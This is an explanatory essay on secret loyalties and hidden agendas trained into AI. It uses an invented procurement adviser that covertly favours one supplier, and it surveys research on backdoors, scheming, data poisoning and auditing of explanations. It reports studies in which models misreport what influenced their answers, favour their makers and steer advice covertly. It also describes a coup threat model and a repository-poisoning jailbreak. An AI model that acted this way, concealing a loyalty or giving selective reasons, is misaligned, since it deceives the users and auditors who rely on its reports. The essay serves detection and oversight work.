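# Hidden agendas deliberately trained into AI, and whether explanations can reveal them

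## What it means to train an AI with a hidden agenda

A hidden agenda is a goal that someone deliberately trained into an artificial intelligence (AI) system and concealed from the people who use, operate or audit it. The principal is the person, company or state whose interests the goal serves. One proposed defence is an explanation requirement, a rule that an AI system or its developer must give reasons for the system's outputs in a form that others can check. Its supporters hope that these reasons will reveal a concealed goal or be inconsistent with what the system does.

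Suppose a ministry buys road repairs, school meals and software through public tenders. An AI adviser scores the bids against the published criteria, ranks them and writes a short justification for each bid's rank. Officials award the contract and usually follow the ranking. The contractor that built the adviser secretly trained it to favour one supplier. When that supplier's bid is close to the best, the adviser ranks it first and gives plausible reasons.

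The case is invented, but at least one government is moving towards such a setting. Albania launched a chatbot called Diella in January 2025 and made it a cabinet minister later that year. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the country's new procurement system, Prime Minister Edi Rama says that Diella will oversee the examination and evaluation of bids, while humans will still make the decisions. It is unclear how far the software has got. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW, the German broadcaster, that there is no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders. They had indicted nobody by August 2026, and the tenders in question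 did not include Diella's development. This helps explain why a bidder might want to know who trained such a system and on what data, but it is not evidence that Diella has a hidden agenda.

### Training, weights and access

If a conventional program ranked the bids, a reviewer could read the rules its programmer wrote. The adviser is a language model, which has no written rules for ranking bids. It converts text into numbers, performs a long series of arithmetic operations on them, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. These probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. To set the weights during training, a computer compares the model's prediction with the desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

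Developers first pre-train a model on a vast body of text, which gives it a general command of language and facts. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The ministry's contractor might fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand old tenders, each with a ranking attached. Someone who wanted the adviser to favour a supplier could alter those rankings.

The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes from them while processing a particular text, so they differ from bid to bid. A trained-in preference is stored somewhere in the weights and takes effect through the activations, but neither has labels that a person could read. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast this with ordinary software in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering. They write that a security tool can flag a changed line of code,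 whereas corrupted training examples become part of the learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace.

An auditor's options for dealing with a hidden agenda depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send in text and read the output, for instance by swapping the names on two bids to see whether the ranking changes. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and activations. In the example, the ministry has only black-box access, while the contractor has both kinds. Neither kind necessarily includes access to the training data.

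### Three marks, and four things that lack one

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, makes explicit that someone caused the model to behave this way on purpose. A hidden agenda is therefore intentional, undisclosed, and in the service of a specific actor.

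A secret loyalty, like the contract adviser's, is a hidden agenda to favour a particular principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives an example of another kind, in which an extremist corrupts training data to insert an ideology. It calls this unlikely because few people both hold a deeply unpopular ideology and have the means to subvert an AI company's training. Self-interested people with those means are much more common.

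Suppose the tender rules give local firms a five-point bonus and the adviser applies it. Somebody intended this preference and somebody profits from it, but it is disclosed, so a losing bidder can read the rule and contest it. Kwon and colleagues distinguish overt from secret loyalties in the same way. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with an overt loyalty, such as one that a developer writes into its model spec (a document describing how its models should behave). A secret loyalty is designed to evade that scrutiny.

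Or suppose the contractor trained the adviser honestly, on ten years of awards, most of which went to one supplier. The adviser may learn to associate that supplier's name with winning. This bias does rival bidders the same harm as a hidden agenda would, but it is accidental, and the contractor has no particular reason to defend it once somebody points it out.

A model might also acquire a goal of its own that nobody wanted, and behave well during training for strategic reasons. AI safety researchers call this scheming or deceptive alignment. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) see a close analogy between scheming and secret loyalties, but note that scheming emerges from training unintended, while a power-seeking person instils a secret loyalty on purpose. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a human attacker,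 unlike a training process, can study the auditor's methods and keep revising the model until it passes. But the attacker also leaves traces in logs and data, risks their career and liberty, and has a principal whom the auditor may be able to guess. In the case of the contract adviser, the suspects are the bidders, their owners and few others.

The last related concept is the backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. For example, an AI adviser with a backdoor might give top marks to any bid containing a certain odd phrase. According to Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker specifies both the trigger and the behaviour in a standard backdoor, whereas with a secret loyalty the attacker specifies a goal and the model works out what would serve it. The use of "secret loyalty" varies, however. Davidson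 and colleagues reserve the term for systems that pursue their controller's interests reliably and flexibly, while *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a paper on deliberately built examples, treats secret loyalties as one type of backdoor.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. "Backdoor" describes how a behaviour gets switched on, and "hidden agenda" describes what somebody wants from the model. Both terms apply if an odd phrase makes an AI adviser favour its supplier. If the phrase only made the adviser print gibberish, there would be a backdoor but no goal for the model to pursue. An adviser that favours its supplier whenever the options are close has a hidden agenda without needing a secret phrase.

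### Hard cases

Some chatbots favour the company that made them over its competitors. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how favourably models respond to news stories about their own maker and about other companies. On its scale, 1 means entirely favourable to the maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else, 0 means no partiality, and −1 means the reverse of 1. Models from Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.15. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models to rank AI products, and the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results would justify. The pattern is not universal. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models give a higher probability that language models will lead to human-level AI when the question tags their own maker. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability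 about 3.9% lower.

Where models are partial to their makers, the partiality could easily have arisen without anyone intending it. Loyalty to one's creators is common among the people and fictional characters in training text, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that "help my maker" is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it. (The same essay suggests that something similar may explain why xAI's chatbot Grok looked up Musk's views before answering.) The best evidence for an unintended origin comes from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). The experimenters used one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to tell a model that it was a competitor's. The model then preferred the competitor's company. When told that it was "Kingo", an invented model, it preferred Kingo's equally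 invented maker. Nobody could have trained a model to be loyal to an invented company, so at least part of the effect must be a general habit of siding with whatever the model believes it belongs to.

If a model favours its maker only because of its training text, it has no hidden agenda, since nobody intended the preference. But a deliberately trained preference could produce the same score, so measuring the model's outputs cannot show whether anyone intended it. A company that discovers an unintended preference, likes it and keeps quiet is a borderline case. Strictly, the definition excludes it because nobody trained the preference in on purpose, though users might reasonably care little about the distinction.

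Grok also provides an example of a planted instruction. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company reverted it once people pointed it out. The instruction was deliberate and shielded two identifiable people, but it was not trained in. Users caught it because xAI lets them review its system prompts. If the prompt had been private, the instruction would have been as hidden from users as a trained-in goal. An auditor would still have had an easier job, because a system prompt is plain text and deleting the line removes the instruction.

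If a chatbot refuses to discuss topics its government bans, and everyone in the country knows about the ban, the refusals are not a hidden agenda, even though they are deliberate and serve the state. Banerjee and Aarne do count systematic political bias, such as a slant in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, as a form of subversion. They rank it the least worrying form because a bias that shows everywhere is easy to find by asking the model repeatedly about sensitive subjects. But disclosure can be partial. If everyone knows that the chatbot avoids certain topics, but nobody knows that it also shades its answers on trade policy, the shading is a hidden agenda, and people may attribute any odd answers to the censorship they already know about.

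### How widely it activates, how freely it acts

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties, a type of hidden agenda, on two scales. Activation breadth ranges from models that respond only to a narrow trigger the attacker defined in advance to models that continuously check their situation for chances to help the principal. Action-space breadth ranges from models that take one pre-specified action to models that choose whatever action they assess as most useful in context.

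In its simplest form, the contract adviser is fairly low on the first scale and at the bottom of the second. It activates when the favoured supplier is among the bidders and the contest is close. This condition is broader than a password because it arises in the normal course of work, but the contractor fixed it beforehand. Once activated, the adviser always moves one bid up.

Suppose the contractor instead trains the adviser towards a looser goal, that the supplier should prosper. The adviser might not interfere with a tender that attracts press attention, but might mark down a dangerous rival in a tender where the supplier isn't bidding. With more freedom of action, it might also recommend award criteria that suit the supplier, or advise the ministry to split a contract. There is no longer a fixed link between an input and an output, so, as Joe Kwon notes, detection methods that search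 for such links may find nothing.

To scheme on a principal's behalf, a model must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, notice opportunities, weigh the risk of discovery and choose a suitable act. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is less reassuring about one of these abilities, saying that models probably understand a principal's goals well enough already, or soon will. The loyalties built for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* are at the narrow end of the range of secret loyalties.

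### Who could plant one, and why it would matter

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely principal is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. Executives have a lot of power over their firms. If AI systems take over the work of AI research, an executive could have those systems insert the loyalty, and few human colleagues would be left to notice.

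Banerjee and Aarne rank states first, citing their budgets and their record of covert operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely, and single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Terrorist groups might try but would be less likely to succeed. Their list also includes misaligned AI agents that tamper with a successor's training, but an agent acting for itself has no human principal and so falls outside the definition used here. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and states together as the main concern. It estimates that about 25 principals deserve high priority, and that counting every technical insider would add 500 to 2,000 at low priority.

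People who supply training data could also plant a hidden agenda. Much pre-training text comes from the public internet, so an attacker can tamper with it from outside the company. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which gave users a way around its safety guardrails. An outsider cannot control which documents survive filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such a blunt method could instil a sophisticated loyalty. Tampering with fine-tuning data would be more precise, but most of that data is private, so it generally requires an insider.

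The report argues that financially motivated attackers are unlikely to plant hidden agendas because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. That is plausible for the most advanced general-purpose models, which are the report's subject. The argument is awkward for the contract adviser because it is much less plausible for a product that one contractor fine-tunes for one ministry, where few people ever look at the training examples and a single large award could repay a bribe many times over.

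Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The AI could act on a larger scale than a spy, because a compromised model could skew the award of contracts in every office that used it, and an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. They mainly fear a coup in which secretly loyal systems inside an AI company make each new generation loyal too, until loyal systems run military equipment. This scenario assumes that AI is far more capable than it was when they wrote in April 2025, and that governments and armed forces use it widely. They thought it would have been very difficult at that time to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, but they expected it to become easier as AI improved. Detection methods would improve as well, but auditors might have weaker AI than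 the company they were auditing, or less access to the model's internals and training data than the methods require.

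## Kinds of explanation and how to test whether they are true

An official who wants to know why the contract adviser ranked a bid first could ask for at least five things that people call explanations. They differ in who produces them, what they are about and how much the contractor controls them.

| Explanation | Who produces it | What it is about | Can the contractor control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
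| Reasons given for an answer | The adviser, alongside its ranking | One ranking | Yes, by training the adviser on chosen justifications |
| Self-report | The adviser, when someone asks about its goals or habits | The adviser's behaviour in general | Yes, by training it on chosen replies |
| Reasoning trace | The adviser, before it settles on a ranking | The steps towards one ranking | Yes, through training and by choosing how much of the trace officials see |
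| Simplified model, or list of influential inputs | Separate software that compares many inputs and outputs | Which features of a bid go with a high rank | Only if the contractor runs the software or picks the cases |
| Description drawn from activations | Separate software that reads the adviser's internal numbers | What the adviser represents while it processes a bid | Partly: the contractor set the weights and decides who gets access |

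The adviser writes its justifications, self-reports and reasoning traces in the same way as its rankings. When an official asks how it reached a ranking, it has no separate record to consult. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, gives this as one reason to doubt that such explanations reflect real introspection. A ministry that suspects its contractor has the further problem that the justification comes from the same suspect weights as the ranking.

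An auditor can compute a simplified model with only black-box access. The software sends the adviser many bids, or many variants of one bid, and searches for a short set of rules or scores that would have produced similar rankings. Such methods often highlight the words that influenced a model's answer, although Herrewijnen and colleagues note that they need a lot of computation on the largest models. Reading activations requires white-box access, which the ministry lacks.

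### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing or if it resembles human reasoning. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the adviser writes that it ranked the favoured supplier first because of its short delivery time. The delivery time may be short, the published criteria may reward it, and an experienced procurement officer might have written the same sentence. The explanation is still unfaithful if the adviser would have ranked the bid first anyway because of the name on it. An explanation can also be faithful when the model has made a mistake, for instance if the adviser misreads a price and cites that price as its reason.

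Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing them with explanations that people wrote. Ratings depend on the rater, because a lay reader may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms when a doctor would spot an error in it. Neither method measures faithfulness, and improving plausibility can reduce faithfulness, or the reverse. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models did this more successfully. When a prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits became smaller and closer to what humans considered relevant, but less faithful to what drove the decision.

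### Explanations that match the outputs and still mislead

Earlier research on explanations mostly concerned classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories using a table of features. Researchers fitted simple rules to a classifier's outputs and judged the rules by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the classifier agree. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed that a high-fidelity explanation can still lead people to trust a classifier they would otherwise reject.

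If B is the classifier, E is the explanation and L(E, B) is the average rate at which the two disagree, then fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). O(E) is 1 if a user who has seen the explanation trusts the classifier, and 0 if not. O\*(B) is 1 if the classifier deserves trust, and 0 if not. The explanation is misleading when O(E) ≠ O\*(B). To find out whether a classifier deserved trust, the researchers showed people how it really worked and asked whether they trusted it.

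Their proof that perfect fidelity is no protection uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The classifier decides according to whether x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation uses the same rule with x₁, so they always give the same result. But if users would forbid x₂ and approve of x₁, the explanation hides what they would object to. Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a postcode can be a close proxy for race. In the ministry's case, if only the favoured supplier offers a ten-year warranty, a rule that puts ten-year warranties first could reproduce the adviser's rankings without mentioning the supplier.

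Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the idea on decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. They surveyed 47 law students, who said a classifier should rely most on previous jail terms and missed court dates, and least on race and gender. The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the classifier itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the classifier itself trusted it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and included the approved features. That explanation agreed with the classifier in 98.2% of cases. Each version had only about ten readers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large. The researchers had also warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations,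 not causes.

Six other students could ask the explanation software their own questions, such as how the classifier treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the classifier. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that an explanation is harder to misuse when the person receiving it chooses the question.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, consider a supplier who may falsify the reported decision, the explanation or both. A bank employee might refuse a loan to someone they dislike and invent a recommendation from the bank's AI to justify the refusal. An insurer might use health data illegally and remove any mention of it from its explanations to customers.

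Schneider and colleagues prove that some deception is undetectable from decisions and explanations alone. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching explanations, nobody can catch it without independent knowledge of cats and dogs. A ministry likewise needs some knowledge of the bids that does not come from the adviser. Deception is easier to expose when an explanation leaves out a factor. If two inputs are identical except for one feature, and the decision changes, that feature influenced the decision even if the explanation denies it. They caution that existing data may contain no such pair and that nobody can check every possible input.

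Schneider and colleagues also altered the explanations attached to classifications of film reviews. On a five-point scale, 140 people agreed that a classification was correct almost as strongly when they saw a deceptive explanation (3.58) as when they saw a truthful one (3.74). Software trained on labelled examples detected strong deception with more than 90% accuracy, but when the changes were slight its accuracy seldom exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Schneider and colleagues recommend that the law give auditors access to the model itself, so that auditors can compute their own explanation and compare it with the supplier's.

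### The paired-case test

An auditor who can write test inputs can make a matching pair by taking a case and changing only the suspected factor. The auditor then runs the model on both versions and records whether the answer changed and whether the stated reasons mention the factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly" to the description of Jordan staying late, the model answers that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

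Checking only for omissions would reward a model that mentions every factor every time. Cheah and colleagues therefore also penalize a model for citing a factor that made no difference. Their score is the correlation, over many cases, between whether a factor changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The score is 1 if the model mentions exactly the factors that changed its answer, and 0 if it mentions every factor or none.

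A single pair proves little about a language model, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The auditor has to compare rates. Suppose the auditor prepares tenders with two closely matched bids. When one of the bids carries an unremarkable company's name, the adviser selects it 50% of the time. When the same bid carries the suspected supplier's name, the adviser selects it 58% of the time. With n cases in each arm of the test, the standard error of the difference is

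√(0.50 × 0.50 / n + 0.58 × 0.42 / n).

With 200 cases per arm, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −2 to 18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 cases per arm, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point difference, an auditor would need about 600 cases per arm.

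The auditor can lower these numbers by using the same tenders in both arms, which the formula treats as unrelated samples. If the name changed the result in 8% of tenders, always in the supplier's favour, 200 tenders would give a standard error of 1.9 points, though random variation in the adviser's answers would raise it. Poorly chosen tenders would increase the number of cases needed. If only a quarter were close enough for the name to matter, the average effect would fall to 2 points, and the auditor would need about sixteen times as many cases for the same precision relative to the effect.

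The auditor still has to compare the effect with the stated reasons. The auditor cannot tell from a single ranking whether the name decided it, but can use the rates to estimate how many rankings it decided. *Value Leakage*, the 2026 study that also measured models' partiality to their makers, treats the results as a mixture of unbiased answers, which follow the original rate, and biased ones, which always favour the preferred outcome. For the adviser, the biased share is (0.58 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 16%. That is about 160 of the supplier's 580 wins in 1,000 tenders. If 100 of the 580 justifications admitted that the supplier's identity counted, at least 60 biased rankings would remain undisclosed, even if every admission came from a biased ranking.

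Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this type suit language models. Even a missing comma can change a model's answer, so a change after an edit does not prove that the edited factor itself mattered. An edit can also make a text unnatural, and a model may then refuse or behave oddly. These are serious objections to a test that relies on one edit and one run. Repeated runs help separate the effect of an edit from random variation, and a control addresses much of the rest. The auditor can swap the names of two suppliers nobody suspects and measure how far the selection rate moves. If it also moves by 8 points, the adviser is merely sensitive to names. A control cannot rule out that the adviser learned something relevant about the suspected supplier, such as a good record on past contracts.

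The auditor also has to suspect the right factor. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the search for it. An AI investigator reads a model's responses, flags one that looks unexpected, and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and samples new responses. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code would return in 26 of 30 responses. Misleading parameter names had caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An investigation costs one or two dollars, but it starts from behaviour that looks odd, and choosing one of two good bids in a close contest does not look odd.

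Researchers also test explanations by whether they help someone predict a model's answers. In the procedure described in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor guesses how a model will answer a changed question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Any improvement counts in the explanation's favour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and AI judges, by an amount that depended on how the researchers had changed the questions. This is encouraging for everyday use, but as a way to detect a hidden agenda, the test has the same weakness as fidelity, because an explanation could help people predict nearly all of the adviser's rankings and still leave out the supplier's name.

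### Whether models disclose what moved them

*Value Leakage* provides some of the best evidence on whether leading models' stated reasons omit their motives. In its main experiment, researchers asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They also told the models that a bet depended on the answer. An estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one below it would send the donation to a bad cause. A matching prompt swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate when the prompt didn't mention a bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the "good" side about half the time.

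The bias score runs from 0, for a model whose estimates trigger the good donation half the time, to 1, for a model whose estimates always do. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates triggered the good donation. GPT-5.6 had the lowest score among the frontier models, 0.16, which corresponds to 58% of estimates and is the same shift as the contract adviser's.

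The models differed in how openly they acknowledged the influence. Qwen3.6, an open-weight Chinese model, often wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one example where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while still writing that the estimate was honest. Most of this evidence comes from summaries of the reasoning, because the companies do not publish the full text. The researchers also examined full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. These almost always denied any influence and never admitted it, so the summaries had overstated how openly the model acknowledged the influence.

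Other experiments tested whether models favour their own makers. In one, a user mentioned a possible investment in one of six companies and asked for the probability that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. Each model gave 1,000 answers for every combination of company and wording. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 percentage points lower when the investment was in Anthropic, its maker, than when it was in another company. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 points for Opus 4.6. As in the study's question about human-level AI, the OpenAI and Google models did not favour their makers. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but seldom admitted that it had affected the number.

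The experiment closest to the contract adviser concerned a job offer. A user with an interesting job was considering a better-paid but duller one and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to moving when Anthropic was making the offer. In that case, about 58% of its reasoning summaries mentioned a possible conflict of interest, compared with less than 1% for most other models. A user could check every citation and find nothing false, because the bias was in which evidence the model chose and emphasised. An adviser could similarly favour a supplier by emphasising the criteria that suited its bid.

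It is less certain that these results reveal the models' values. The researchers inferred most of the values from the behaviour they were trying to explain, and they acknowledge that some may be wrong. A model that shows no bias may be good at setting its preferences aside, or may have none. In the donation experiment, a model might have been trying to please the user, who presumably wanted the good cause to benefit. When the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity, Claude models still showed a bias, but a smaller one, so a wish to please may explain part of the effect. In the investment experiment, some models treated the question as partly about the named company, which would make the company relevant. The researchers also developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

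A false denial need not be a lie either, because a model may intend to be impartial and be unable to detect that it has failed. For an audit, that possibility matters more than the exact size of any bias. There is no evidence that anyone trained these models to conceal the preferences, and Anthropic says in its published guidance that it does not want Claude to favor the company's interests when helping users. If ordinary models leave influences out of their stated reasons, the same omission by the contract adviser would show that its justifications are unreliable, but not that the contractor had planted an agenda.

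### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Cheah and colleagues used the paired-case test as a training signal. They inserted either a random word or a user's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, and recorded whether this changed the model's decision. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation when it had changed the decision, and for leaving it out when it had not. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion weights. Training raised the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it from near zero to 0.54 and 0.40 for random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 for users' opinions.

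A different type of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became good at this, but when asked to explain the decision, they still tended to give generic reasons without mentioning the insertion.

The gains from rewarding disclosure carried over to new sets of questions but much less well to new kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.18 on users' opinions after training only on random words. Qwen showed no transfer from random words to opinions, and training on opinions did not help either model with random words. The gains may also be somewhat overstated. The researchers labeled which insertions were influential before training and did not update the labels, so a model could have improved its score partly by changing its decisions to fit them.

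Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which an observer could predict their answers to changed questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict whether a specific edit would change their own behaviour, and this ability carried over to new settings. But a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the first had private insight into itself. When they trained models to give open-ended explanations instead, the explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

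The ministry's main difficulty is that learning to disclose one kind of influence transfers weakly to other kinds. Training the adviser to disclose the effect of a teacher's opinion or a stray adverb would probably not make it disclose the effect of a supplier's name. The training would have to include supplier names, and only the contractor could add them.

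## The argument that explanations expose a hidden agenda

An explanation requirement could work even if models never learn to explain themselves faithfully. When the contract adviser favours its supplier and gives some other reason for the ranking, it makes a claim that an official can check. If enough of these claims fail, the ministry learns that something is wrong. The argument has four premises:

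1. The hidden agenda makes some outputs differ from what the declared goal supports.
2. For each of those outputs, the explanation either discloses the agenda or gives another reason.
3. The other reason is false or incomplete, and a checker can discover this by comparing it with the facts, with similar cases and with the model's behaviour.
4. A competent checker, independent of the developer and the principal, examines enough of the affected outputs.

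If all four are true, the checker exposes the agenda, unless the agenda operates only where there is a good official reason for the favoured choice. An agenda limited in this way still serves its principal, but only through choices that an honest adviser could have defended.

### Near-ties

Suppose a tender for school meals awards up to 50 points for price, 20 for delivery and 30 for the quality of the menu plan. The adviser calculates the price and delivery points by formula but uses its own judgement to score quality. If it marked honestly, a rival would get 46, 16 and 22 points, or 84 in total, and the favoured supplier would get 44, 18 and 20, or 82. The adviser instead gives the favoured supplier 23 for quality, so it wins by 85 to 84. In its justification, the adviser praises the supplier's varied menus and detailed allergy procedures.

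The menus are indeed varied and the procedures detailed. If honest markers often differ by three points on the same plan, an official who read the file would have no grounds to object to a score of 23. This is a serious problem for the first premise, because when two options are nearly tied, the declared goal supports either choice.

Some evidence suggests that models let their preferences settle such cases. In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, a user asked a model to choose at random between two leisure activities. OpenAI's and Google's models and some Claude models more often chose the activities they had rated higher in separate conversations. The bias persisted when the researchers gave the models a clock they could have used to choose randomly. The models mostly told the user that the choice was random, sometimes after a reasoning summary indicated that they had picked a favourite.

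The premise can still be true of a set of rankings even if it is not clearly true of any one of them. Suppose a panel of officials re-marks the supplier's menu plans from 40 tenders without seeing any names. If the adviser were honest, its marks might differ from the panel's with a standard deviation of 3 points and no tendency in either direction. The average difference over 40 tenders would then have a standard error of 3/√40, or about 0.5 points. A 3-point bonus in every tender would be about six times the standard error, so the panel would almost certainly detect it. But if the adviser added the bonus in only 5 of the 40 tenders, the average would rise by less than 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. To detect the bonus, the panel would have to know which five tenders were close and look at those separately, and with five tenders the standard error is about 1.3 points.

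### True but selective reasons

The second premise is almost trivially true, since an adviser that gives no reason has broken the rule. But the other reason can be true. Every sentence in the school-meals justification is true, and a checker who verified each one would pass it.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that language models covertly steer their advice towards their own opinions. All the models tested could argue at full strength for a position they did not hold, but none did so when giving advice. This steering was more than four times stronger on moral questions than on public policy questions, so a test on one subject may badly underestimate the effect on another. Disclosure did not necessarily remove the effect, as one model disclosed its view in about half of its critical replies and still pressed that view on the user.

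Another experiment in *Value Leakage* is closer to marking bids. The researchers gave coding agents a spreadsheet of answers to grade, with a column naming the model that had supposedly written each answer, though a single model had written them all. Every agent gave higher grades to answers attributed to a more capable model. Anthropic's Claude Code also favoured answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 over those attributed to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two sets of answers. The agents' reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced the grades. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

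A ministry can make it harder for the adviser to give selective reasons by prescribing the form of the explanation. It could require the adviser to score every bid on every criterion, say why the runner-up lost, and state the smallest change that would have reversed the result. Stating that change turns a selective list of merits into a testable prediction. If the adviser writes that the rival would have won with better allergy procedures, an auditor can add those procedures to the rival's bid and run the adviser again to see whether the rival wins. This is the paired-case test, with the factor to change taken from the adviser's own explanation.

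Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI could improve or damage public knowledge, suggests a test that could detect whether an AI system misleads people even if every statement it made were true. Evaluators would measure whether people become better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related topics with the system. In the ministry's case, some officials could rank old bids with the adviser's justifications and others without them. If the rankings by officials who read the justifications were further from an expert panel's ranking, the justifications would be misleading.

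### The cost of checking a reason

The adviser can write a new reason in seconds, but a specialist might need two days to decide whether one company's allergy procedures are more thorough than another's. At that rate, 300 checks would take one person 600 working days, or nearly three years. A contractor who knew this could train the adviser to prefer reasons that take a long time to check, which would make the third premise useless in practice even though it would still be true in principle.

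Some checks take much less work than establishing the truth. An official can search the adviser's old justifications to see whether it gave allergy procedures the same weight when another company's were better. Forethought proposes that independent evaluators publish how much AI systems contradict themselves when speaking to different audiences. The evaluators would also report whether a system becomes more evasive, or relies on very different sources, when a question touches on its developer's commercial interests. The ministry could also accept only reasons that cite a specific page of the bid. That would save time, but it would mean ignoring real merits that are hard to document.

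A checker may also be able to compare the stated reason with records of how the decision came about. A dispute over a human decision shows how powerful this comparison can be and how much access it requires. In March 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. His one stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections. States, cities and advocacy groups sued, and in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) five of the nine Supreme Court justices concluded that this reason "seems to have been contrived".

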